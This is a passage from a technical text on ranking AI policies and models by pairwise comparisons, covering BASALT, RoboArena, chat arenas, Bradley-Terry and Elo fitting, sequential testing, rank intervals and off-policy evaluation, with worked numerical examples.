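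The margins were also small compared with the noise. TrueSkill's standard deviation for one agent on one task was typically about 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the standard deviation is about 0.35 for a team's average and about 0.5 for the difference between two teams. First and second place were 0.06 apart. Shah and colleagues accept that a rerun might reorder the top three teams, but describe those teams' lead over the rest as large. By this rough calculation, the gap of 0.50 between third and fourth place is only about one standard deviation.

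During the competition, participants could also follow a public leaderboard based on volunteers' votes. It received too few votes, and the final ranking was completely different.

An agent's score depends on the other agents in the competition, so scores from different years aren't comparable. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by providing the videos and judgments from the 2022 competition, along with a fixed list of test worlds. Researchers can run a new agent in the same worlds and have judges compare it with the agents in the stored videos.

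The 2022 evaluation also had stricter requirements for judges. They were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and needed a 99% acceptance rate, at least 10,000 completed jobs and a score of 65% on a short Minecraft quiz. For each pair of videos, they answered "left", "right" or "draw", explained their choice in writing and answered further questions, such as which player seemed more human. Milani and colleagues excluded judges who gave inadequate answers, such as the same answers for every task.

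The comparison also included an agent that acts at random and two human experts. The random agent is a check on the judges, because it should do badly on every question except which player caused less harm. It scored −1.35 overall, against 0.73 for the best competition entry and 2.17 and 2.43 for the humans. The judges could clearly tell competent play from random play, but that is much easier than telling two good entries apart.

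Unlike the overall vote, the extra questions showed that the winning team's agent made waterfalls nearly as often as the humans did, but chose poor locations and took poor pictures. A developer who recorded only whether a waterfall existed would have missed these faults.

65 judges made 3,049 comparisons in 273 hours, which cost $14,849, or about $4.87 per comparison. Because 17 agents form 136 pairs, the judges compared each pair only about 22 times on average, or five or six times per task.

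In their 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues acknowledged that judges might overlook things the organisers cared about. They argued that this was acceptable in a contest, where participants should be trying to please the judges, but that in a real application somebody would have to check that the ratings track real-world value.

### RoboArena

A game world can restart from exactly the same state, but robot laboratories can't easily reproduce each other's lighting, furniture and camera angles. Conventional robot evaluations therefore use a small set of standardised tasks. *RoboArena* keeps conditions the same within each comparison but lets them vary between comparisons. Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same type of robot arm to compare seven policies, all meant to work in unfamiliar rooms.

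An evaluator asks a central server for two policies, which the server picks at random. The policies run on remote machines, so the evaluator sees only their network addresses. The evaluator then arranges objects, writes an instruction and runs both policies in turn from closely matched starting positions. Hiding the policies' names matters even more here than in BASALT, because the evaluator chooses the task after receiving the policies. An evaluator who knew which policy was which could pick a task that suited a favourite.

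After the two runs, the evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which policy was better and explains why. The preference did not match the progress scores in 11% of comparisons, either because the evaluator preferred the policy with the lower score or because the scores were equal and the evaluator still preferred one. In one case, both policies nearly closed a drawer, but one went straight for it while the other was distracted by some plastic food. In another, both moved a computer mouse to the right place, but one dropped it on the way and had to pick it up again.

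The researchers collected 612 double-blind comparisons. To test the resulting ranking, they had the evaluator also run and score the five remaining policies on the same task after each comparison. This produced 612 × 7 = 4,284 scored runs. They ranked the policies by average progress score and used this ranking, which they call the "oracle", as the reference. They also took results from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. The ranking from pairwise comparisons matched the oracle much better than the conventional evaluation did. In random subsets of the data, about 100 comparisons were enough for a high correlation with the oracle.

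This is good evidence that a handful of standard tasks can misrepresent a general-purpose robot policy, but weaker evidence that the evaluators' ranking is right. The same people, working on the same tasks, supplied both the preferences and the oracle scores, and two of the seven scores on each task came from the runs they had just compared. If evaluators at all seven institutions overrated confident movements, the error could appear in both rankings, which would still match closely. The conventional evaluation was also at a disadvantage because it used different tasks from the oracle. The check therefore tests whether a few comparisons can predict the result of many more judgments of the same kind, but not whether those judgments track an outside objective.

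The correlation is also easier to achieve than it seems. In a later analysis of RoboArena data, six of the seven policies had average progress scores between 35 and 46, and the seventh scored 5. A ranking method that identified the weakest policy but reversed the order of the other six, swapping their scores accordingly, would still have a correlation of 0.89 with the true scores. (This is the Pearson correlation between scores, which RoboArena reports, not a rank correlation.) Such a ranking would not help a developer choose among the six better policies.

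Letting evaluators choose the tasks yields a varied set, with hundreds of different instructions, but the mix reflects what robotics researchers think of trying. It also makes it hard to change one condition at a time, such as the camera angle, to find out why a policy fails.

### Public chat arenas

In a public chat arena, anyone can be a judge. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the French government opened in October 2024, which visitors can use without an account. A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, react to individual messages and vote for the better model. The site reveals the models' names and an estimate of the energy they used only after the visitor gives feedback. By February 2026, visitors had written over 600,000 prompts, 89% of them in French, and cast over 250,000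 votes on a list of 104 models.

The arena gives both models the same prompt and hides their names, but its operators can't control who votes, what they ask or how carefully they read. Some voters may judge by length, tone or formatting. A slow model may lose votes because voters get impatient, even though the site shows both answers at the same time.

The models' set-up can also affect the vote. The arena at first ran openly available models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, while commercial models usually had one. Some of the companies that run models for the arena may use compressed versions without saying so. A vote then partly compares the set-ups, and the better model can lose.

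The visitors and their prompts are not a random sample either. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and a national digital-skills programme expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. People with confidential work are likely to stay away, because the government may publish their prompts. Some visitors come only to test the models with short trick questions. The site collects no information about age, profession or education, so nobody can reweight the votes to match another population. Termignon and colleagues describe the leaderboard as indicative and warn against using it to predict professional performance.

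Chatbot Arena collects votes in much the same way. Private testing and vote manipulation can distort such rankings further, but arenas are still the cheapest way to find out what many people prefer on prompts they wrote themselves. Those preferences may be close to what a company needs to measure if it sells a general chatbot to a similar public, but a hospital would learn more from a few hundred comparisons by its own doctors.

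### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose a developer wants to know whether policy A really beats policy B. There are two ways to go wrong: declaring a winner when the policies are equally good, and missing a real difference. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of the first error (the significance level) and a 20% risk of the second (a power of 80%). The number of decisive comparisons they need is then about

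n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²,

where p is A's true win rate with ties left out. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two risks. If p is 0.55, the numerator is about 1.95 and the denominator is 0.0025, so n is about 780.

| A's true win rate | Decisive comparisons | Cost at $4.87 each |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | $24,000 |
| 55% | 780 | $3,800 |
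| 60% | 190 | $940 |
| 70% | 47 | $230 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. If 30% of comparisons end in a tie, the developer needs about 1,100 to get 780 decisive ones. Careful design can greatly reduce the number needed. In the earlier robot example, detecting A's lead takes about 390 comparisons, including ties, if each policy gets its own scene, but only about 195 if both get the same scene.

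The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which fails when several judges rate the same outputs. GDPval, for example, has nine comparisons per model on each task. If verdicts on the same task had a correlation of 0.3, those nine would provide as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.3), or about 2.6, independent comparisons, and the total of almost 2,000 would provide as much as about 580. When a new task costs no more than another opinion on an old one, the new task adds more information.

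When a project ranks many policies, each pair gets few votes. RoboArena's 612 comparisons average about 29 for each of its 21 pairs, enough to detect a difference if one policy wins about 75% of the time or more. The French arena's 250,000 votes average about 47 for each of 5,356 possible pairs, so detecting a difference in a typical pair would take a win rate near 70%. Both projects therefore fit a model that pools results across pairs, which gives more precise scores if the model's assumptions hold.

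### Stopping early without fooling yourself

A developer who has planned 780 comparisons will want to check the results after 100 and stop if policy A is far ahead. But repeated checking makes a false winner more likely. If the two policies are equally good, a single test at the end has a 5% chance of declaring one of them better. Testing ten times at equal intervals and stopping at the first significant result raises that chance to about 19%. Each test gives a lucky streak another opportunity to pass the threshold, and once it does, the developer stops collecting the data that could have shown it fading. A developer who keeps collecting data and testing will eventually find a "winner" between any two equal policies.

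BASALT's rule of stopping when the ranking looks stable has a similar weakness, since a ranking can look stable for a while by luck. Luck can also mislead readers who check a weekly leaderboard until their favourite model is on top.

A sequential test is designed to let the developer check the results repeatedly. One simple version works like a bet. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 on policy A and multiplies it by 1.2 whenever A wins a comparison and by 0.8 whenever A loses. If the policies are equally good, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair and the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, no matter how many comparisons are made. The developer keeps a second stake on B in the same way and declares a winner when either stake reaches 40. The total risk of a false winner is at most 5%, even if the developer checks after every comparison.

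If A's true win rate is 60%, the betting test takes about 190 comparisons on average. The fixed test needs about as many, but it misses the difference one time in five. If the true win rate is 80%, the betting test ends after about 37 comparisons, while a fixed test planned for 60% would still use all 190. With these multipliers, the stake tends to shrink when the true win rate is 52%, so close contests need smaller bets.

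*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends sequential testing from two policies to a whole ranking. The user sets a limit on the chance of getting any pair in the wrong order, usually 10% in the paper's experiments. The standard approach, the Bonferroni correction, divides this risk equally among all pairs. With seven policies and a 10% limit, each pair gets less than 0.5%, so every decision needs a lot of evidence. AnyRank instead reassigns a pair's share of the risk to the undecided pairs once that pair is decided. With three policies and a total limit of 30%, each of the three pairs might start with 10%. After the first pair is decided, the other two have 15% each, and the last one has the full 30%. The method also directs new trials to the policies in undecided pairs. The user can stop at any point and get a ranking in which policies that the data can't yet separate are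 tied.

AnyRank needed about half as many robot trials as a sequential version of the Bonferroni method to determine the complete order of four of the RoboArena policies. In simulated data with a generous trial limit, the saving was smaller, at 8% for five policies (1,554 trials instead of 1,683) and 37% for ten (3,259 instead of 5,191).

AnyRank can also use prior evidence, such as results from a simulator. It uses this prior to divide the risk among pairs at the start, giving more to those that look easy to separate so that they finish early and their share can go to other pairs. Badithela and colleagues tried this with a world model, a video model that predicts what would happen if the robot took certain actions. On a towel-folding task, the world model's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with real performance, but AnyRank still needed 195 real trials with this prior, only about 4% fewer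 than the 204 it needed without it. On a task with a carrot and a bowl, the correlation was only 0.18, and AnyRank needed slightly more trials with the prior than without it. The limit on errors holds in both cases, because simulated runs never count as evidence about which policy is better. Using a simulator this way therefore carries little risk, but it probably won't replace many real trials.

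The same work casts doubt on whether RoboArena's data can fully rank the policies. After 5,106 runs, AnyRank could not separate the top five of the seven policies. With all the available data, four policies could still have been the best. Bradley-Terry fits always produced a complete order, but the order changed as data came in. The policy ranked second after 2,450 runs was no longer second after 5,106. The high correlation after 100 comparisons is compatible with this, since it mostly reflects the large gaps between policies. The uncertainty may not matter much to a developer who needs just one policy, because the average scores of the four possible winners are within about four points of one another on the 100-point progress scale.

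A policy can make slightly less progress on average than another and still win more votes, for instance by moving more smoothly. Badithela and colleagues therefore go too far when they call some of the Bradley-Terry orders incorrect for contradicting the order of average progress scores. AnyRank ranks policies by progress, while the Bradley-Terry fits mostly rank them by preference.

The difference also limits how far a developer can apply AnyRank to votes. Its guarantee assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions don't drift. A knocked camera could violate these assumptions in a robot study, as could a changing crowd of visitors in an arena. The method also saves trials by inferring that A scores higher than C if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C. This always holds for average scores, but majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A developer who wants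 to rank policies by votes can still use a sequential test for each pair, but has to test A against C directly.

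## Turning comparisons into a ranking with error bars

After the policies have been compared in pairs, the developer has to combine the results into one ranking and estimate how much of its order is due to chance.

### Fitting three policies

Suppose we compare policies A, B and C 100 times per pair, with no ties. A beats B 60 times, and B beats C 60 times. Winning 60% of the time means odds of 1.5 to 1, and the Bradley-Terry model multiplies odds along a chain. A should therefore beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. If A wins 69 of its comparisons with C, one score per policy is enough to reproduce all the results.

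Now suppose A wins only 55 of them. No three scores can produce 60%, 60% and 55%, so the fit has to compromise. Maximum likelihood chooses the scores that make the recorded results most probable. If W(i, j) is the number of times i beat j and θ(i) is i's score, it maximises

ℓ = Σ W(i, j) × log [1/(1 + exp(−(θ(i) − θ(j))))],

where the sum runs over every ordered pair. Only differences between scores matter, so the developer can fix B's score at 0. The slope of ℓ with respect to a policy's score equals the policy's actual wins minus the wins that the scores predict. The developer therefore raises the score of any policy that won more than predicted, lowers the score of any that won less, and stops when the numbers agree. Here A won 60 + 55 = 115 comparisons and C won 40 + 45 = 85.

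| Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Predicted wins for A | Predicted wins for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 107.5 | 92.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 114.9 | 85.1 |
| 0.202 | 0 | −0.202 | 115 | 85 |

With the final scores, the model predicts that A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% and A beats C 60%. The rates in the data were 60%, 60% and 55%, so every prediction is off by five points. A against C was the closest matchup in the data, but the model predicts that it is the most lopsided.

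With 100 comparisons per pair, a discrepancy this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the model were right. With 1,000 per pair and the same percentages, it would almost never occur by chance, so the developer would have to conclude that one score per policy doesn't describe these three. Perhaps C is good at the tasks where A is weak, or A and B are versions of the same model. A developer choosing between A and C should then rely on the 55% rather than the fitted 60%.

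If a policy wins every comparison, the procedure can't assign it a finite score, because raising the score always improves the fit. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) adds a penalty for large scores, which keeps them finite. Leaderboards tend to rescale scores so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale, A's lead of 0.404 over C is about 70 points.

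### Elo, TrueSkill and batch fits

The fit above uses all the results at once. Elo processes them one at a time:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − predicted result).

A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie usually as 0.5, and K scales each rating change. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000, K is 32, and each wins one comparison. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. B then gains slightly more from its win because it was rated lower, and it finishes ahead by 1,001.5 to 998.5. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead.

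Such a rating never converges, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call both a benefit and a drawback. With K at 32, the rating of a policy that keeps meeting equally strong opponents with fixed ratings will fluctuate around its true value with a standard deviation of about 50 points, no matter how many comparisons it has played. Non-convergence makes sense for a chess player whose strength changes, but not for a saved checkpoint, which stays the same.

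TrueSkill represents each policy's skill as a bell curve whose width shows the remaining uncertainty. Each comparison shifts both policies' curves and usually narrows them. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel designed it to handle teams and contests with more than two players as well (*TrueSkill*, 2006). Users can widen the curves between rounds to allow for changes in skill (*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, 2026).

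| | Elo | TrueSkill | Batch Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about strength | One rating, which can drift | A bell curve, which can drift | One fixed score |
| Order of play | Matters, and recent results count more | Matters somewhat, since each update is approximate | Doesn't matter |
| Ties | Usually half a win | A separate outcome | Half a win, dropped, or a separate term |
| Best use | Players who change | Matching players after few games | Fixed checkpoints |

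*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) prefers TrueSkill because adding one new model to a Bradley-Terry fit moved an existing model's score from 1,963 to 1,981. That shift is a weak objection to Bradley-Terry on its own, because the predictions stay the same if every score rises by 18 points. A rating that barely moves with new evidence may also be wrong and slow to improve. TrueSkill is more useful while an evaluation is running, because the uncertainty in each rating can help the evaluator choose the next match-up. Once all the results are in, a batch fit is better for ranking checkpoints.

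The treatment of ties can change the ranking under any of these systems. Suppose A beats B 30 times, loses 10 times and ties 60 times, while C beats B 60 times and loses 40 times. If a tie counts as half a win, A and C both score 60% against B. If the developer drops ties, A scores 75% and C still scores 60%. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that ignoring ties slightly improves predictions of arena votes, by about 1% for an online Bradley-Terry model and 0.5% for TrueSkill. But the win-rate targets defined earlier count a tie as half a win, so a developer who drops ties is estimating a different quantity. Davidson's extension of Bradley-Terry includes ties as a third outcome. If d is the score gap, the chances of a win, a loss and a tie are proportional to exp(d/2), exp(−d/2) and ν, where ν is a separate number that measures how often judges call ties.

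### Error bars for scores

A bootstrap estimates how much the scores depend on which comparisons happened to be collected. In the three-policy example, the developer draws 300 comparisons at random from the 300 recorded ones, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The developer refits the scores to this sample and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of each policy's scores forms its interval.

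For this example, a standard approximation gives nearly the same answer without resampling. A leads B by 0.20, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.52, and B leads C by the same amount. A leads C by 0.40, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.73. The data therefore distinguish A from C, but do not distinguish B from either. Even the result for A and C depends on the model, because most of the evidence that A is better comes indirectly, from their comparisons with B. A's direct record against C is only 55 to 45, which a fair coin could easily produce.

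According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site replaced its bootstrap with a formula in July 2025 after finding that the two gave very similar intervals. At the same time, it began giving more weight to rarer match-ups, which widened the intervals and produced more ties.

Both methods usually assume that the comparisons are independent. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which resamples stored results 200 times to get intervals for its checkpoint ratings, notes that comparisons sharing a prompt or a response can depend on one another, and that resampling old results can't show what would happen with fresh responses, another training run or a different judge. A developer can account for shared prompts by resampling whole prompts with all their comparisons, but the other sources of variation require new data.

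### Error bars for ranks

A policy's best possible rank is one plus the number of policies that are clearly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of policies minus the number that are clearly worse. In the example, A could rank first or second, B anywhere from first to third, and C second or third. The report should list A and B as tied for first, even though A has the highest score.

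"Clearly" needs a strict definition when there are many policies. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, analysed a release of about 140,000 Arena votes from 2025, using the 45 models with more than 2,000 comparisons each. To find a model's worst possible rank, they test whether it beats each of its 44 rivals and sort the results by p-value, the probability of seeing a lead that large if the model were no better. Under Holm's procedure, the smallest p-value must be below 0.025/44, the next below 0.025/43, and so on until one fails. A second set of tests gives the best possible rank in the same way. Arena uses a simpler rule for its published "rank spread", which counts one model as better than another if their score intervals don't overlap.

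| Model | Score (95% interval) | Arena's rank spread | Rank interval with Holm's procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,126 (1,120–1,133) | 1 | 1 |
| o3 | 1,083 (1,076–1,089) | 2–7 | 2–7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 1,070 (1,062–1,077) | 2–8 | 2–8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,064 (1,058–1,070) | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,033 (1,022–1,045) | 9–19 | 9–20 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 1,010 (1,002–1,017) | 18–24 | 17–25 |

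Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, but the next seven models shared places 2 to 8. Second-place o3 led the seventh-place model, an experimental Llama 4 Maverick, by 13 points, which corresponds to winning about 52% of the time. If the errors in the two scores are independent, that lead is about 2.5 standard errors. It would be significant in an ordinary test of one pair chosen in advance, but it doesn't meet Holm's stricter threshold. Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals were the same as Arena's for about half of the models and wider for the rest.

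Each interval has at least a 95% chance of containing its model's true rank, but with 45 models, a couple of intervals could still be wrong. This matters when a developer sees which model ranked first and then makes a claim about it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) constructs intervals that have a chosen probability of all being correct at once. A developer can then certify a model as one of the best k if the worst rank in its interval is k or better.

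Bootstrapping the ranks directly, by refitting the scores to resampled data many times and recording each policy's place, works badly when policies are tied. If ten policies are equally good, any of them could take any place from first to tenth. But the resampled data reproduce chance results from the original sample, so a policy that came first by luck will rarely land near the bottom. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, bootstrap intervals that should have covered the true ranks at least 90% of the time did so only 66% of the time. Intervals from Holm's procedure covered them 98% of the time.

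*SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament for coding agents, bootstraps the ranks, but its results are still very uncertain. The leader's interval runs from first to fifth place, and six of the eleven entrants could be first. No neighbouring pair in the list is distinguishable at the 95% level, so the matches don't support naming a single winner. A tie for first means there isn't enough data to separate the agents, not that they are equally good. A developer can collect more comparisons between the tied candidates or choose among them on another basis, such as cost.

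### Removing two votes

Error bars show how much the results might vary with another random sample of votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader.

The researchers couldn't test the removal of every possible set of votes, so for two models with similar scores, they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between them. Surprising votes contribute most. For example, if the favourite has a predicted 95% chance of winning, a loss changes its score far more than a win does. They then removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, fully refitted the scores and checked whether the order had changed. The refit confirms every reversal they report, but the search may have missed a smaller set of votes that would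 also reverse the order.

| Platform | Judges | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
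| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes swapped the models in fifth and sixth place.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's stability may come from its 80 carefully written questions and, in its human version, its expert judges. But it also has only six models, and a wide lead is hard to overturn whoever the judges are. In the same check on basketball results, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Basketball scores don't depend on judges' votes, so this kind of sensitivity doesn't prove that the judges were bad.

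A lead may not be due to chance even if removing a tiny percentage of the votes would reverse it. Suppose A wins 5,100 of 10,000 votes against B. That lead is two standard errors, enough to pass the usual significance test, but removing 201 of A's wins, or 2% of the votes, puts B ahead. If A wins 501,000 of a million votes, the lead is again two standard errors, but removing just 0.2% of the votes reverses it. With more data, the usual test can detect smaller leads, and removing a smaller share of the votes reverses them.

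The check shows how vulnerable a ranking is to errors that don't average out. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and on the other platforms it never changed. But operators don't remove votes at random. In July 2025, Arena's filter for repeated prompts was removing about 10% of all votes, and another removed votes from conversations in which users had tried to find out which model they were talking to. A reasonable change to either rule could include or exclude the few votes that decide first place, even if everyone voted in good faith.

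Reporting ties makes first place harder to overturn on some platforms but not all. When Huang and colleagues used bootstrap intervals to decide which models tie for first, the number of human votes they had to remove to change the result rose from 2 to 29 on Chatbot Arena but fell from 61 to 25 on Search Arena. Finding these votes takes less than three minutes on a laptop for a dataset of about 50,000 votes, and a developer can then read them before announcing a winner.

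### Near-copies and Luce's axiom

More votes can't fix a model that has the wrong form. Luce's axiom holds that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Suppose users split evenly between A and B, and the developer adds an exact copy of A. The axiom predicts that each option will get a third of the choices. In practice, A and its copy would probably split A's original half, and B would keep its 50%.

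Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't test the axiom directly, but they can test one of its consequences, the Bradley-Terry rule that odds multiply along a chain. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on 1.8 million Arena votes covering 129 models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3%.

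A factor k, which multiplies the score gap between two models and is set to 1 for unrelated models, measures the pattern. Excluding ties, k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 70% to 76%. A later release with far fewer votes also suggested this pattern, though less conclusively.

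One explanation is that related models share strengths and weaknesses. If two versions are both poor at poetry, that weakness cancels out when voters compare them, and a small improvement in the newer version can decide the vote. Against an unrelated model, the difference in poetry adds noise that hides the improvement. The same pattern could arise if voters disagree about features that related models share, and Arena's data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

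Because all the scores are fitted together, a near-copy can also change the predicted odds between other policies. Suppose A beats B in 55 of 100 comparisons. The developer adds an older version of A, which wins 50 of 100 against B but only 30 of 100 against A. A's large lead over its older version raises A's score in the new fit, which now predicts that A beats B 60% of the time, although no vote between A and B has changed. The new fit also ranks the older version below B, even though they split their comparisons evenly.

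On Arena the distortion is small because about 89% of the votes compare unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for relatedness, scores moved by about 2 points on average and by at most 8, and the order hardly changed. A developer comparing checkpoints from one training run with models from elsewhere could have a much higher share of related pairs. The distortion comes from mixing related and unrelated pairs, because if every pair were equally related, k would be the same for all of them and would only stretch the scale.

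Bakshi and colleagues tested the axiom itself with four AI judges, which chose from menus of two or three answers. Replacing an unrelated answer with a near-copy of A raised the odds that a judge chose the third answer over A by about 10%, as expected if the copy takes votes mainly from A. Much of this effect disappeared when the team compared choices within the same prompt, and it was clear for only two of the judges. The evidence from Arena's paired votes is stronger.

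Their correction adds six numbers to the fit, a k and a tendency to tie for each of three kinds of relation. On held-out votes, it roughly halved the error in the odds between related models. Most of the overall improvement in prediction came from handling ties better. When they fitted the correction on 2024 data and applied it unchanged to 2025 models, they couldn't establish that it improved the head-to-head odds.

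Comparing two versions directly is more reliable than estimating their win rate from votes against other opponents. In simulations, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. With votes against other opponents, the estimate stayed about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes were added.

### Adjusting for style and task

A Bradley-Terry fit is a form of logistic regression, so a developer can add other influences on the vote:

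log-odds that i beats j = θ(i) − θ(j) + β × (x(i) − x(j)),

where x could be the length of an answer and β the effect of length across all the votes. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and its answers are one unit longer. If β is 0.3, the adjustment reduces A's lead from 0.41 to 0.11, which corresponds to winning 53% of the time against an equally long answer. LMArena released its ranking code in December 2025, including the version with such terms that it uses for style-controlled leaderboards.

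β can't show why longer answers win. If they contain more useful information, the adjustment penalises A for being helpful. If they merely look thorough, it removes a bias. The effect of style can also differ between uses. In August 2025, Arena returned its search leaderboard to a plain Bradley-Terry fit because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat.

The case for adjustment is stronger when the influence clearly has nothing to do with quality. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias. A single term assumes that the bias is equally strong for every model. Randomising the order removes the position advantage without that assumption.

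To account for differences between tasks, the fit has to let each policy's strength vary by task, as the task-aware ranking in *RoboArena* does. Adding a number for each task's difficulty has no effect, because it applies to both policies and cancels out. For 45 models and 20 topics, letting strength vary could mean 900 scores instead of 45, each based on far fewer votes. It also doesn't solve the problem of near-copies. When Bakshi and colleagues let scores vary across 20 topics, related models were still easier to separate than the scores implied.

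Neuhof and Benjamini calculate rank intervals for each task and use their spread to predict a policy's rank on a new task, which avoids modeling task effects. On a knowledge test with 57 subjects, they could separate several groups of models in high-school macroeconomics but none in abstract algebra. More data would narrow the interval for a given subject, but the predicted range for a new subject could stay wide because a model can be truly better at one subject than another. The prediction assumes that the new task resembles the old ones, so results from office tasks won't support a claim about medical advice.

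A developer can check facts directly instead of adjusting for style that might hide errors. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. AI search agents estimate the probability that each checkable claim in an answer is true, and the answer with the higher average wins a separate factual comparison. Arena then fits one set of scores to both the votes and the factual comparisons, with a default weight of 25% on the factual comparisons. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as this weight increased. The agents can make mistakes, and they don't check claims that can't be verified on the web, such as a judgment about a private document. The weight is also a choice about what the ranking should measure, and a deployer giving medical advice might reasonably set it much higher.

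## Estimating a new policy's win rate from old comparisons

A newly trained checkpoint has no votes, so a developer can't rank it yet. But the developer may have thousands of stored votes on an older policy's answers. Off-policy evaluation uses those votes to estimate how often the new policy would win, without asking anyone to judge its answers.

Suppose the policies answer a single prompt and can give only two responses, a or b. Judges compare each response with a fixed reference model's answer.

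| Response | Chance of beating the reference | Logging policy gives it | New policy gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| b | 70% | 20% | 80% |

The logging policy's true win rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54, and the new policy's is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. The developer doesn't know either number but has 100 logs, each with one response from the logging policy and a verdict. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the logs match the true rates exactly: 80 contain a, which won 40 times, and 20 contain b, which won 14 times.

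In general, the new policy π has the win rate

V(π) = E[Σ π(y|x) g(x, y)],

where the sum runs over the possible responses y to a prompt x, g(x, y) is the chance that y beats the reference's answer, and E averages over prompts.

### The direct method

The direct method fits a model ĝ to the stored verdicts and uses it in place of g. In the example, the simplest model is a table of observed win rates, 40/80 for a and 14/20 for b. The new policy's estimated win rate is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66.

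Real responses are rarely identical, so a table won't work. The developer instead trains a reward model to predict the verdict from the text, samples responses from the new policy and averages the predictions. This doesn't require either policy's probabilities, but it depends on how accurately the model scores responses that the logging policy seldom gave. If the model wrongly scores both a and b at 50%, the estimated win rate is 0.50 for both policies, and more data won't correct this if the model can't distinguish a from b.

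### Importance weighting

Importance weighting needs no model of the judges. It multiplies and divides each term of the sum by π₀(y|x), the logging policy's probability of giving that response:

Σ π(y|x) g(x, y) = Σ π₀(y|x) × [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] × g(x, y).

The right-hand side is an average over the logging policy's responses, which the developer has. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight w. If Z is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the estimate is the average of w × Z over the logs. Here a has weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and b has weight 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the estimate is (40 × 0.25 + 14 × 4)/100 = 0.66.

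Now suppose b wins 17 of its 20 comparisons by luck, instead of 14. The estimate rises to (10 + 68)/100 = 0.78. Luck this good or better happens about one time in nine. With 100 logs, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.135, compared with 0.047 for 100 fresh comparisons of the new policy. The old logs are therefore only about as informative as 12 fresh comparisons, which would cost about $60 at the price paid in the 2022 BASALT evaluation. The new policy's estimated lead over the logging policy has a standard error of about 0.12, as large as the lead itself, so ranking the two policies from the logs would give the wrong order roughly one time in six.

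Much of this noise comes from chance variation in how often b appears. If the logs contain 25 b's instead of 20, the estimate averages 0.79 even when both responses win at their true rates. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of logs brings it back to 0.67. The 100 logs then give about as precise an estimate as 32 fresh comparisons. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common rough approximation of this number and is 31 here.

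### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct method's answer and uses the weighted logs to correct it:

V_DR = V_DM + average of w × (Z − ĝ(x, y)).

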